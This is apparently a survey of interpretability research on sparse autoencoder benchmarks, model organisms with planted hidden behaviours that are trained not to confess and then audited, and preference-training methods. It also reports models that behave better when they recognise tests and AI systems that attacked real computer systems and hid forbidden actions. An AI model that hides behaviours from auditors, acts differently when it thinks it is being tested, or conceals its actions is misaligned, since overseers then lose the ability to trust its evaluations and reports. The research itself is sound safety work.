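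Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. The filters removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the comparison covers only part of each dictionary. But Tian and colleagues found the same decline across seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty did worst on Gemma-2-2B, although they were more consistent across seeds. The best sparsity term therefore depends on which fault matters most to the user.

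### Benchmarks for comparing SAEs

SAEBench, now the standard set of tests, was meant to give developers more measures than reconstruction and sparsity. Chanin (2026), who helped build it, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. The audit checked whether scores stay the same across repeated runs, whether they rise as an SAE trains, and whether they agree with the ground truth on artificial data with known features.

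Two tests failed several of these checks. In Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), researchers train a deliberately biased classifier and measure how much of the bias disappears when they remove the SAE features linked to it. In Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), they remove the features linked to one category and check that only the classifier for that category gets worse. When researchers removed 500 features at a time, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features of the artificial data. At the recommended setting, this perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

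The other tests were sounder but often too imprecise for the comparisons developers make. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven. Four measured reconstruction, two came from a probing test that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, and one was an editing score. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

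This helps to explain why developers still rely on reconstruction, which gives clear, repeatable differences even though an SAE trained on artificial data can reconstruct well while missing most of the true features. Keeping reconstruction as the main score is an open problem rather than a proven case of harmful lock-in, because no alternative is both as precise and clearly more valid. The case against SCR and TPP is stronger because developers can stop using them, and anyone who still uses them after the audit appeared in May 2026 will need a reason.

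The audit also affects how to read the random baselines. In the older single-feature probing test, two SAEs must differ by about 0.035 for one run of each to distinguish them reliably. The trained SAE and the one with fixed random patterns differed by 0.029. The 0.035 threshold doesn't transfer exactly, because it was estimated on a different SAE and Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. Still, the two SAEs may appear tied partly because the test can't reliably detect small differences.

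### Scores for automated explanations

A large SAE has too many features for people to name, so researchers have one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description which texts activate it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues examined how much the resulting scores depend on the feature and how much on the procedure. Using SAEs on two language models and four scoring methods, they varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description.

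These choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, for every scoring method and both models. In one method, a language model predicts how strongly a feature responds to each token. For this method's scores on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. In three of the four methods, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

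The warning against comparing SAEs across papers applies less to random errors, because such comparisons normally use averages, and random errors shrink when researchers average many features. If the errors are independent, the average over 250 features has about a sixteenth of the error of a single score. The random draw is therefore a bigger problem for researchers who pick individual features to steer a model or build a circuit. But using a different collection of texts can shift the averages themselves. On Pythia-160M, the average for the token-by-token method ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections, so two papers that used different texts could disagree for that reason alone.

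Researchers also assume that features with better explanations will be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs on three language models. They compared each SAE's explanation score with how well its features steered the model's output towards a chosen concept. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.298, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). If there are no ties, the SAE with better explanations also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

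The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and was not clear among those with hundreds of active features per token. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues considered only the features with the largest effect on the model's next-token predictions, which were the best ones for steering. Unreliable explanation scores would weaken any correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger than measured. In practice, though, an explanation score is a poor way to choose features for steering.

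### The case for discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong purpose. In probing and steering, researchers already know which concept they want, so they can train a probe for it or ask the model directly. In AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model better than SAEs did. Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. An SAE can supply thousands of candidates, and researchers can check which predict clicks.

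The distinction fits most of the evidence. A probe needs a concept to look for, so its success at finding known concepts does not make it a substitute for a method that proposes new ones. Discovery also does not require a complete dictionary. Some researchers wanted a dictionary that listed all of a model's features, which might let them verify that the model would never lie. A dictionary that omits many concepts cannot support that guarantee, but it can still contain a surprising and useful idea.

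However, Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for wrong labels and misleading patterns in datasets, which a researcher might not know about in advance. Their study therefore does not fall entirely on the "known" side, where Peng and colleagues place it. The SAEs found some of these problems, but simple baselines achieved similar results, so discovery tasks need strong baselines as much as probing tasks do.

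The faults of SAEs also matter more for some discoveries than for others. If an SAE suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can test this on new headlines without using the SAE. They may miss an idea because the SAE lacks a feature, or run a test that fails because a feature was badly named. Peng and colleagues also include studies of the concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. In these studies, the feature is part of the claim, so a different seed or dictionary size could lead to a different explanation. Researchers would have to repeat the analysis with other SAEs and confirm the explanation by intervening on the model.

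A random baseline would test the defence more directly. Researchers could run the headline study with an SAE whose patterns are random and fixed, and count how many of its suggestions hold up on new headlines. If it did as well as a trained SAE, the benefit would come from having many candidates rather than from learning the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues did not include a discovery task in their comparison.

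### Concepts as directions

All the variants keep the agenda's linear representation hypothesis, that networks store concepts as directions. Because an SAE adds up weighted patterns, it relies in particular on networks combining concepts by adding their directions, which Sharkey and colleagues count as part of the hypothesis. SAE researchers usually also assume superposition, which works only if few concepts are active at once. They also assume that a sparser description will be easier to understand. Compound features such as "blue square" and the gaps that absorption leaves call this assumption into question.

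The weak version of the hypothesis holds that networks store some concepts as directions, and the success of linear probes and steering supports it. Sharkey and colleagues also cite the interpretable features that SAEs find, but this evidence now looks weaker because SAEs with restricted random parts produce features that are almost as easy to explain. Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which SAEs found features even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

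The strong version holds that networks store every concept this way, but researchers have found models for which it is false. Some exceptions need only a small change to the theory. GPT-2's activations for the days of the week, for example, form a circle, which takes two dimensions to describe. An SAE can reconstruct such a circle from several features, but the list of features does not show that Sunday is next to Monday.

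When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Another study found that much of an SAE's error is predictable from the original activation, so SAEs seem to miss something systematic, although random noise could cause some of the loss. The missing part could be non-linear structure, which would count against the hypothesis, or ordinary directions that are too rare for the SAE to learn, as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Making dictionaries larger does not cleanly separate these explanations, because a large enough dictionary can approximate a curved structure with many separate directions.

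## Experiments on inherited choices in test models and preference training

Researchers can't easily tell whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model uses. Model organisms make this easier for single behaviours, because researchers know which behaviour they planted. But the usual way of planting behaviours is also an inherited choice, and since 2025 several groups have tested whether it makes the behaviours unrealistically easy to find.

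### The standard recipe

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed deliberately building models with dangerous traits, because researchers had almost no strong evidence about AI systems that trick the people training them. Researchers usually make such a model by fine-tuning, or further training, a finished model on data that focus on the behaviour they want. In transcript distillation, the data are chats in which an assistant displays the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they are invented documents, such as news articles, that describe it.

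Later papers reused these recipes and sometimes the data. In 2025, Rowan Wang and others used synthetic documents to give models false beliefs, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. They trained half of the models on documents and half on transcripts, then trained them all not to confess. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) copies AuditBench's two stages and uses four of its document collections.

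Researchers usually checked that the behaviour they had trained into a test model was present, but seldom checked what else the training had changed. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed eleven earlier papers. All eleven reported how often the behaviour appeared, but only four reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

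### Traces of narrow training

*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes an early problem with test models. Slocum wanted to use models with false beliefs to test auditing methods, but the models brought up the false facts in barely related conversations. Two colleagues applied the logit lens and found the facts in the activations before anyone had asked about them.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured these traces in 33 model organisms. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted the original's activations from the organism's, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, and added them to the organism's activations to steer its output. An AI agent that saw the results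 identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues suspected the organisms had overfitted, because every training text shared a theme that the models could learn to represent constantly. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their training texts and, in two of three cases, better at predicting other text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly weakened the traces, although some models learned the false facts less well. The researchers recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

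### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues published a much broader re-test, *The Model Organism Lottery*, in July 2026. They planted three harmless behaviours: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They trained 61 models from two base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with about a billion parameters.

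They used seven recipes. Six fine-tune a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The preference pairs are for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, includes pairs that train the behaviour in the data for OLMo's original DPO stage, where they make up less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs. Integrated DPO is closer to how a real model might pick up a habit during development.

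A model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to catch, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and amount of training until each behaviour appeared at a similar rate across models. On relevant prompts, the OLMo models mentioned submarines 75–81% of the time, favoured Italian food 9–15% of the time and repeated false cake facts 23–31% of the time. The researchers left out the submarine models trained on documents, because an investigator could guess that behaviour from ordinary outputs.

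They then tried four interpretability methods, comparing each model's activations with those of its original. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The other methods were steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which adapts the logit lens to work better in early layers. (They also tried SAEs, but noise hid almost any signal.)

The logit-lens results for the OLMo models show how much the recipe matters. Each score is the total probability that the lens gave to words related to the behaviour, averaged over token positions, at the best of three layers:

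| Recipe | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.0020 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| Later DPO, mixed data | 0.0003 | 0.019 | 0.095 |
| Later DPO, unmixed | 0.0007 | 0.009 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.687 |
| Documents, mixed data | 0.021 | 0.001 | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 0.024 | 0.0004 | excluded |

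For submarines, the highest score is twenty times the lowest, even though the lowest-scoring model mentioned submarines slightly more often (80.5% of the time, compared with 75.2%). The highest-scoring recipe also differs between behaviours. Integrated DPO scores highest for Italian food, but the scores for that behaviour are so low that noise may explain them.

The other methods, activation oracles and steering, gave more consistent results for integrated DPO, which was the hardest or second-hardest recipe to detect in nearly every comparison. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour an average of 10.8% of the time in integrated models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

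Szablewski and colleagues made 96 more models by distillation, in which a clean student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model that has the behaviour. Students of trained teachers showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%, and was only 5.6% when the teacher had learned through DPO. They suggest that narrow training data have an unnatural style, which the student does not pick up because it learns from the teacher's ordinary replies.

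Mixing in unrelated data did less to hinder detection than the earlier warning implied. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, detection became clearly harder in two, became clearly easier in two, and changed little in four. Minder and colleagues had kept the number of behaviour examples fixed while adding other data, so some of their models learned the behaviour less well. This could explain some of the drop in detection they found, and the newer study controlled for the strength of the behaviour.

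Rewriting the submarine data with a different procedure lowered the logit-lens and steering scores. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models, whose behaviour was hard to detect anyway. All the logit-lens scores in the table depend on comparison with the original model. Without it, none exceeded 0.001, and auditors of real systems often have no suitable original.

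Models this small may be unable to support sophisticated deception, and a fondness for submarines may not leave the same traces as a hidden goal. But Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar dependence on the training recipe in 70-billion-parameter models with more worrying behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. Their best auditing tool succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies about 31% for transcript-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviour across recipes, so this is weaker evidence that the recipe was responsible.

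### Realism and damage

Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that affect test results. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of 720 models that follow hidden decision rules. These models originally learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and they often gave no reasons even when asked. Retraining them with DPO on the same rules restored much of their ordinary ability. The models that recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens.

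The same researchers found a similar pattern in 19 models from the Lottery. Those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This complicates the idea that realistic models are harder to audit. A model can be realistic because it acquired its behaviour in a plausible way or because it still works like a normal assistant, and the two may have opposite effects. In the researchers' own medical models, a racial bias was easier to detect when general ability was better, but a gender bias was harder to detect.

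They advise against mixing in chat data because it made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. This need not conflict with the earlier advice to mix in unrelated data, because their medical models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so there was nothing for mixing to fix. They recommend DPO followed by moving the model's weights part of the way back towards the original. In one example, moving them a fifth of the way back left the behaviour about as frequent as before and improved the other scores.

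The extent of the damage is disputed. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that Qwen-based AuditBench models trained on documents mentioned the fictional AI or company from those documents in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. In a sample of these, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt. One of AuditBench's developers replied that its main results used Llama models, and attributed the Qwen models' broken reasoning to training without reasoning. Another commenter thought most of the benchmark losses were expected in models trained to behave oddly.

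### What this means for earlier scores

A high score on model organisms reflects both the interpretability method and the recipe used to train the models. If narrow training leaves a constant trace, a method can detect that trace even if it could not find a behaviour that developed in another way. This affects every method that researchers have validated mainly on such models, including activation oracles, steering with activation differences, and the SAEs used in auditing exercises. It also affects comparisons between methods, because a different recipe may favour a different method.

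The earlier results are still valid for the models that produced them. Cloud and Slocum add that some companies do fine-tune models narrowly, and that a scheming model might also represent its goal all the time. Extending the results to other models requires re-testing with several recipes, matched for the strength of the behaviour, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend. Negative results need the same caution, because a method that fails on damaged models might work on healthy ones, as the retrained Pando models suggest for the logit lens.

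### Choices handed down in preference training

Most chat assistants also learn from human preferences. In the classic procedure, people choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. In 2020, Stiennon and others combined three design choices that many later projects inherited: the PPO algorithm, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the Bradley–Terry model of preferences.

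PPO, an algorithm from 2017, limits how much each update can change the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old probability. For a token in a good response, PPO stops pushing ρ higher once it passes a limit such as 1.2, which is called clipping. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that PPO also has to keep four models in memory: the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the expected reward.

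Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) reported in *Back to Basics* that versions of REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that needs no value model, outperformed PPO. One version, RLOO, generates several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the others. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each response with a reward of 1 gets 1 − ⅓ = +⅔, and each with a reward of 0 gets −⅔. RLOO also drops PPO's clipping (*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, 2025).

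GRPO, another algorithm from 2024, removes the value model but keeps the clipping. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the same four responses get +1, +1, −1 and −1. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), GRPO clearly beat REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE, on three sets of tasks for AI agents. A model with 3 billion parameters trained with GRPO outscored one with 7 billion trained with REINFORCE++. Dropping the value model therefore seems safe, but the best replacement may depend on the task.

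New algorithms can also add untested parts of their own. DAPO, a successor to GRPO, changes the clipping and adds a rule for choosing which prompts to train on. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained models on a number game and got the best overall results from DAPO with that rule switched off.

Preference training usually aims to maximise the average of r − β·log(p/p₀), where r is the reward, p is the response's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets how strongly the model is penalised for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, p is proportional to p₀·exp(r/β). If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal model produces the higher-reward response 2.7 times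 as often as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1.

Researchers have tested this penalty repeatedly without settling the matter:

- *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance without it.
- *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that removing it is often unwise, because it helps to prevent incoherent text.
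- Lian found that a stronger penalty did not consistently help or hurt.
- *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) reports better results on addition problems from a penalty weighted by how certain the starting model was about each token.
- *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tests ways of calculating the penalty. Some estimate the divergence correctly on average but still push training in a biased direction, and versions without that bias produced better models.

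Much of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. One purpose of the penalty is to stop a model from exploiting faults in its reward model, and a reliable answer checker has fewer faults to exploit. Success without the penalty in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary when training on human preferences.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each response a score r and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))). If A scores 1 point higher than B, that probability is 73%. If B also scores 1 point higher than C, the probability that people prefer A to C must be 88%. No set of scores can represent a group in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

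*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) gives the Bradley–Terry model a firmer theoretical basis but also shows that it is not essential, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly and an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can do that too. The paper compares the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model. Bradley–Terry remains the usual starting point, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating it as a local approximation to a complex process.

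*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that researchers had cited the paper behind Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset more than 1,000 times and trained over 200 models on the data, although it was unclear how much the dataset made models more helpful or harmless. Its audit also covers the 100 most influential papers that cite the dataset, and reports that limitations of the data are presented as an unavoidable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

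The Lottery shows how easily such data spread. Szablewski and colleagues took some of their training examples from the same dataset and most of their unrelated data from another preference dataset, HelpSteer3. They discovered only after finishing the experiments that about 36% of HelpSteer3 consisted of duplicates, so some of their "mixed" models were probably trained on less varied data than intended.

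### Where the field switched and where it did not

Researchers quickly moved away from PPO's value model. GRPO appeared in 2024, and by July 2026 *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) described it as "a new mainstream paradigm". Researchers saved memory on every run and could see the benefit in test scores they already reported. But the change coincided with a surge of work on mathematical reasoning, so many GRPO users may have been starting new projects rather than abandoning PPO.

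The switch was also partial. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that GRPO kept PPO's clipping and, in its original form, the KL penalty. DPO removed the separate reward model, but its derivation still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and the same penalty. Replacing either would save much less computing than removing a whole model, and experiments have not shown a clear gain across tasks. Keeping them is reasonable on present evidence, which does not prove harmful lock-in.

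Researchers who build model organisms have weaker incentives to switch to a more realistic training recipe. They usually check how often the behaviour appears, and a more realistic recipe does not improve that result. It may also make a new interpretability method look worse, and it can take far more computing. For the OLMo submarine models, integrated DPO processed about 385,000 examples, while unmixed transcript training used 1,040.

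Even so, some researchers responded quickly to the warning that Minder and colleagues first posted in September 2025. By February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues had cited it as a reason to vary their recipe. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* still used only document training in October 2026, but it studies how to transfer beliefs between versions of a model, so it matters less that the beliefs be hard to detect.

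These cases suggest that researchers quickly give up an inherited choice when the replacement saves resources and improves a score they already use. A choice can last much longer when its faults don't affect that score, or when correcting them makes results look worse. Some distilled model organisms could help show whether developers of interpretability methods avoid a test model because it takes too many resources to make or because it makes their results look worse. When the teacher learned its behaviour through DPO after its ordinary training had finished, the students took far fewer resources to make than integrated models, and investigators using activation oracles identified their behaviour less often (6.0% of the time, compared with 10.8%). If developers continue to avoid these students, limited resources will be a less convincing explanation.

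## Research groups that changed course

Two company teams that invested heavily in reverse-engineering neural networks have publicly explained why they changed direction. Google DeepMind's team did so in March and December 2025, and Anthropic's in December 2026.

### Google DeepMind tests its own method

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported a test of whether SAEs were worth further research. They judged SAEs on a practical task, reasoning that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not.

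The team trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they expected a probe built from a few SAE features to overfit less and so perform better on the new examples.

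Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new material. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. One that used about 20 features did well on examples like its training data but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

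One result favoured SAEs. The team found formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples through SAE features, such as text that ended in brackets, and removed those differences before the comparison. This slightly helped the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect the brackets.

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues and others' poor results in steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). These sources were not entirely independent, since team members Rajamanoharan and Nanda had co-written the probing study. The shortage of clear successes concerned the team most. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find realistic tasks on which they beat simple baselines.

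The team deprioritized basic SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They turned to comparing related models, studying model organisms of deception, and interpreting models that reason at length. They did not abandon SAEs completely, and said they might return to them if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

A reader objected that the test was unfair because it started from a human concept. The model's notion of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one in the labels, and a probe trained on the labels will find the human version. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request. The objection is a good reason not to conclude that the SAE misdescribed the model. It matters less for the team's conclusion, which was about usefulness, because a safety monitor has to detect what people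 mean by harmful.

### A new way of choosing projects

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven teammates published on 1 December 2025, extended the change from one method to the team's whole strategy. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda had already stopped expecting interpretability to reverse-engineer models completely.

Under the new strategy, researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a measurable stand-in for it, called a proxy task. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only if those fail. In more open-ended projects, they often explore for at most two weeks before deciding whether to continue.

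The team used its own work on SAEs as a warning. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, and later thought it had made "significant tactical errors". In the six months after one of the founding SAE papers of 2023, the team had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. Reconstruction scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what an SAE with a given error could do.

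Nanda's team took its main example of the new approach from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering direction for this awareness from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it from the activations, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although in 2024 Nanda's team would have predicted that they would make such steering easier. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same example to explain the change. The team acknowledges that the direction could contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might cause some of the 8%, but thinks this is unlikely.

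Besides pointing to failure, the team argued that better proxy tasks had become available, because models had begun to show behaviours, such as awareness of being tested, that researchers had barely observed before 2025. The team could not have run the Sonnet experiment in 2023, but it could have compared SAEs with probes on harmful requests much earlier than it did.

Three weeks later the same team released a much larger collection of SAEs. The original Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024) launched with hundreds of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that basic research on such tools remains a low priority.

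The release is consistent with the team's view that SAEs are good for finding things nobody thought to look for. But it also makes SAEs easier for other researchers to choose. ARENA, a widely used course for new safety researchers, planned to update its material to use the new collection. So a group can stop prioritizing a method and still add to the increasing returns that keep others using it.

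### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun studying models at other levels of abstraction.

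Most of Lindsey's reasons are new demands on the team. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read the written reasoning may miss signs of trouble. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

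Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looks feasible. Anthropic already uses such translations in its monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

This is weaker evidence of a corrected mistake than Google DeepMind's account is, because a team may postpone a sound long-term project when something more urgent comes up.

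### How long the correction took

Researchers had voiced doubts about SAEs well before March 2025. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer typically made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought the usual way of reporting scores concealed this, because a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0 but looks the same on a linear scale. Nanda replied that researchers did not know how to evaluate SAE quality, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

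In August 2024, Stanford professor Christopher Potts warned that the field's rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature because SAEs had no record of empirical success to justify it. He later co-wrote the steering benchmark AxBench.

The table counts calendar months from October 2023:

| Date | Event | Months |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2023 | Two groups publish SAEs for language models | 0 |
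| May 2024 | Anthropic publishes large SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope | 9 |
| July 2024 or later | Bushnaq doubts the quality of reconstructions | 9 or more |
| August 2024 | Potts calls the convergence on SAEs premature | 10 |
| January 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues review known problems; AxBench finds that prompting steers better | 15 |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues find no average benefit in probing | 16 |
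| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues announce a lower priority for SAE research | 17 |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind announces its new strategy, then releases Gemma Scope 2 | 26 |
| 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues compare SAEs with partly random ones | 27 or more |
| December 2026 | Lindsey announces Anthropic's new priorities | 38 |

Google DeepMind's team changed its plans 17 months after the first papers, seven months after Potts's warning and one month after the probing study. The last interval is short partly because the team was running its own test at the same time, and it would be longer if counted from the late-2024 unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues.

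Nobody has measured how long such corrections usually take. About a year from the first strong negative result seems reasonable, since a group has to check the result, try it on its own models and finish projects already under way. Google DeepMind was quick by that standard. Some researchers who trace facts still used noise in 2026, three years after Zhang and Nanda advised against it. Most papers on the ALVA-31 cell line ignored the discovery that it was misidentified.

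The longer delay came before the strong negative results. Both probing studies used versions of Gemma 2 9B, for which outsiders had no ready-made SAEs until July 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues published seven months later, a normal length for a research project. A group that could train its own SAEs might have made the comparison by early 2024, roughly a year sooner than anyone did. The avoidable delay was therefore probably at most a year.

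One reason for the delay may be that SAEs looked good against weak baselines. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues still found surprisingly few published negative results. The promising studies they cited each examined a single example in detail and varied in how rigorously they compared SAEs with alternatives. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results". Each time they found a strong baseline, the SAEs' improvement disappeared. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, and a less patient team with the same hopes could have published the first result.

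### Whether anyone should have seen it coming

A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, commenting on the December 2025 announcement, thanked Nanda for changing course openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The commenter blamed a culture of hero worship, particularly of Chris Olah, and complained that one approach had dominated for years. Many readers disagreed.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, probably including the rare cases in which the model is most dangerous.

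Hendrycks and Hiscott list disappointing results in interpretability, from 2015 images of what activates single neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2021, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset. In another case, researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but their explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

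This history is better evidence of repeated disappointment than of lock-in. Researchers found most of these faults by testing the methods, and the essay does not show that they kept using each method regardless. The newsletter version also says that Google DeepMind had given mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority. In March 2025 that was true only of SAEs, as the version on the AI Frontiers website says. Hendrycks also promotes a rival approach, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons. The essay lists that approach's achievements but does not compare them with what mechanistic methods could do on the same tasks.

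Other evidence supports the critics better. In their announcement, the Google DeepMind researchers thank a colleague, Rohin Shah, for having been right about many of its points "well before we were", and name several others who had made them earlier. One reader of the March post recalled a 2023 experiment in which subtracting one class's average activations from the other's worked well for both classification and steering. The experiment appeared only as a figure in a longer paper and did not include SAEs because they were only just emerging.

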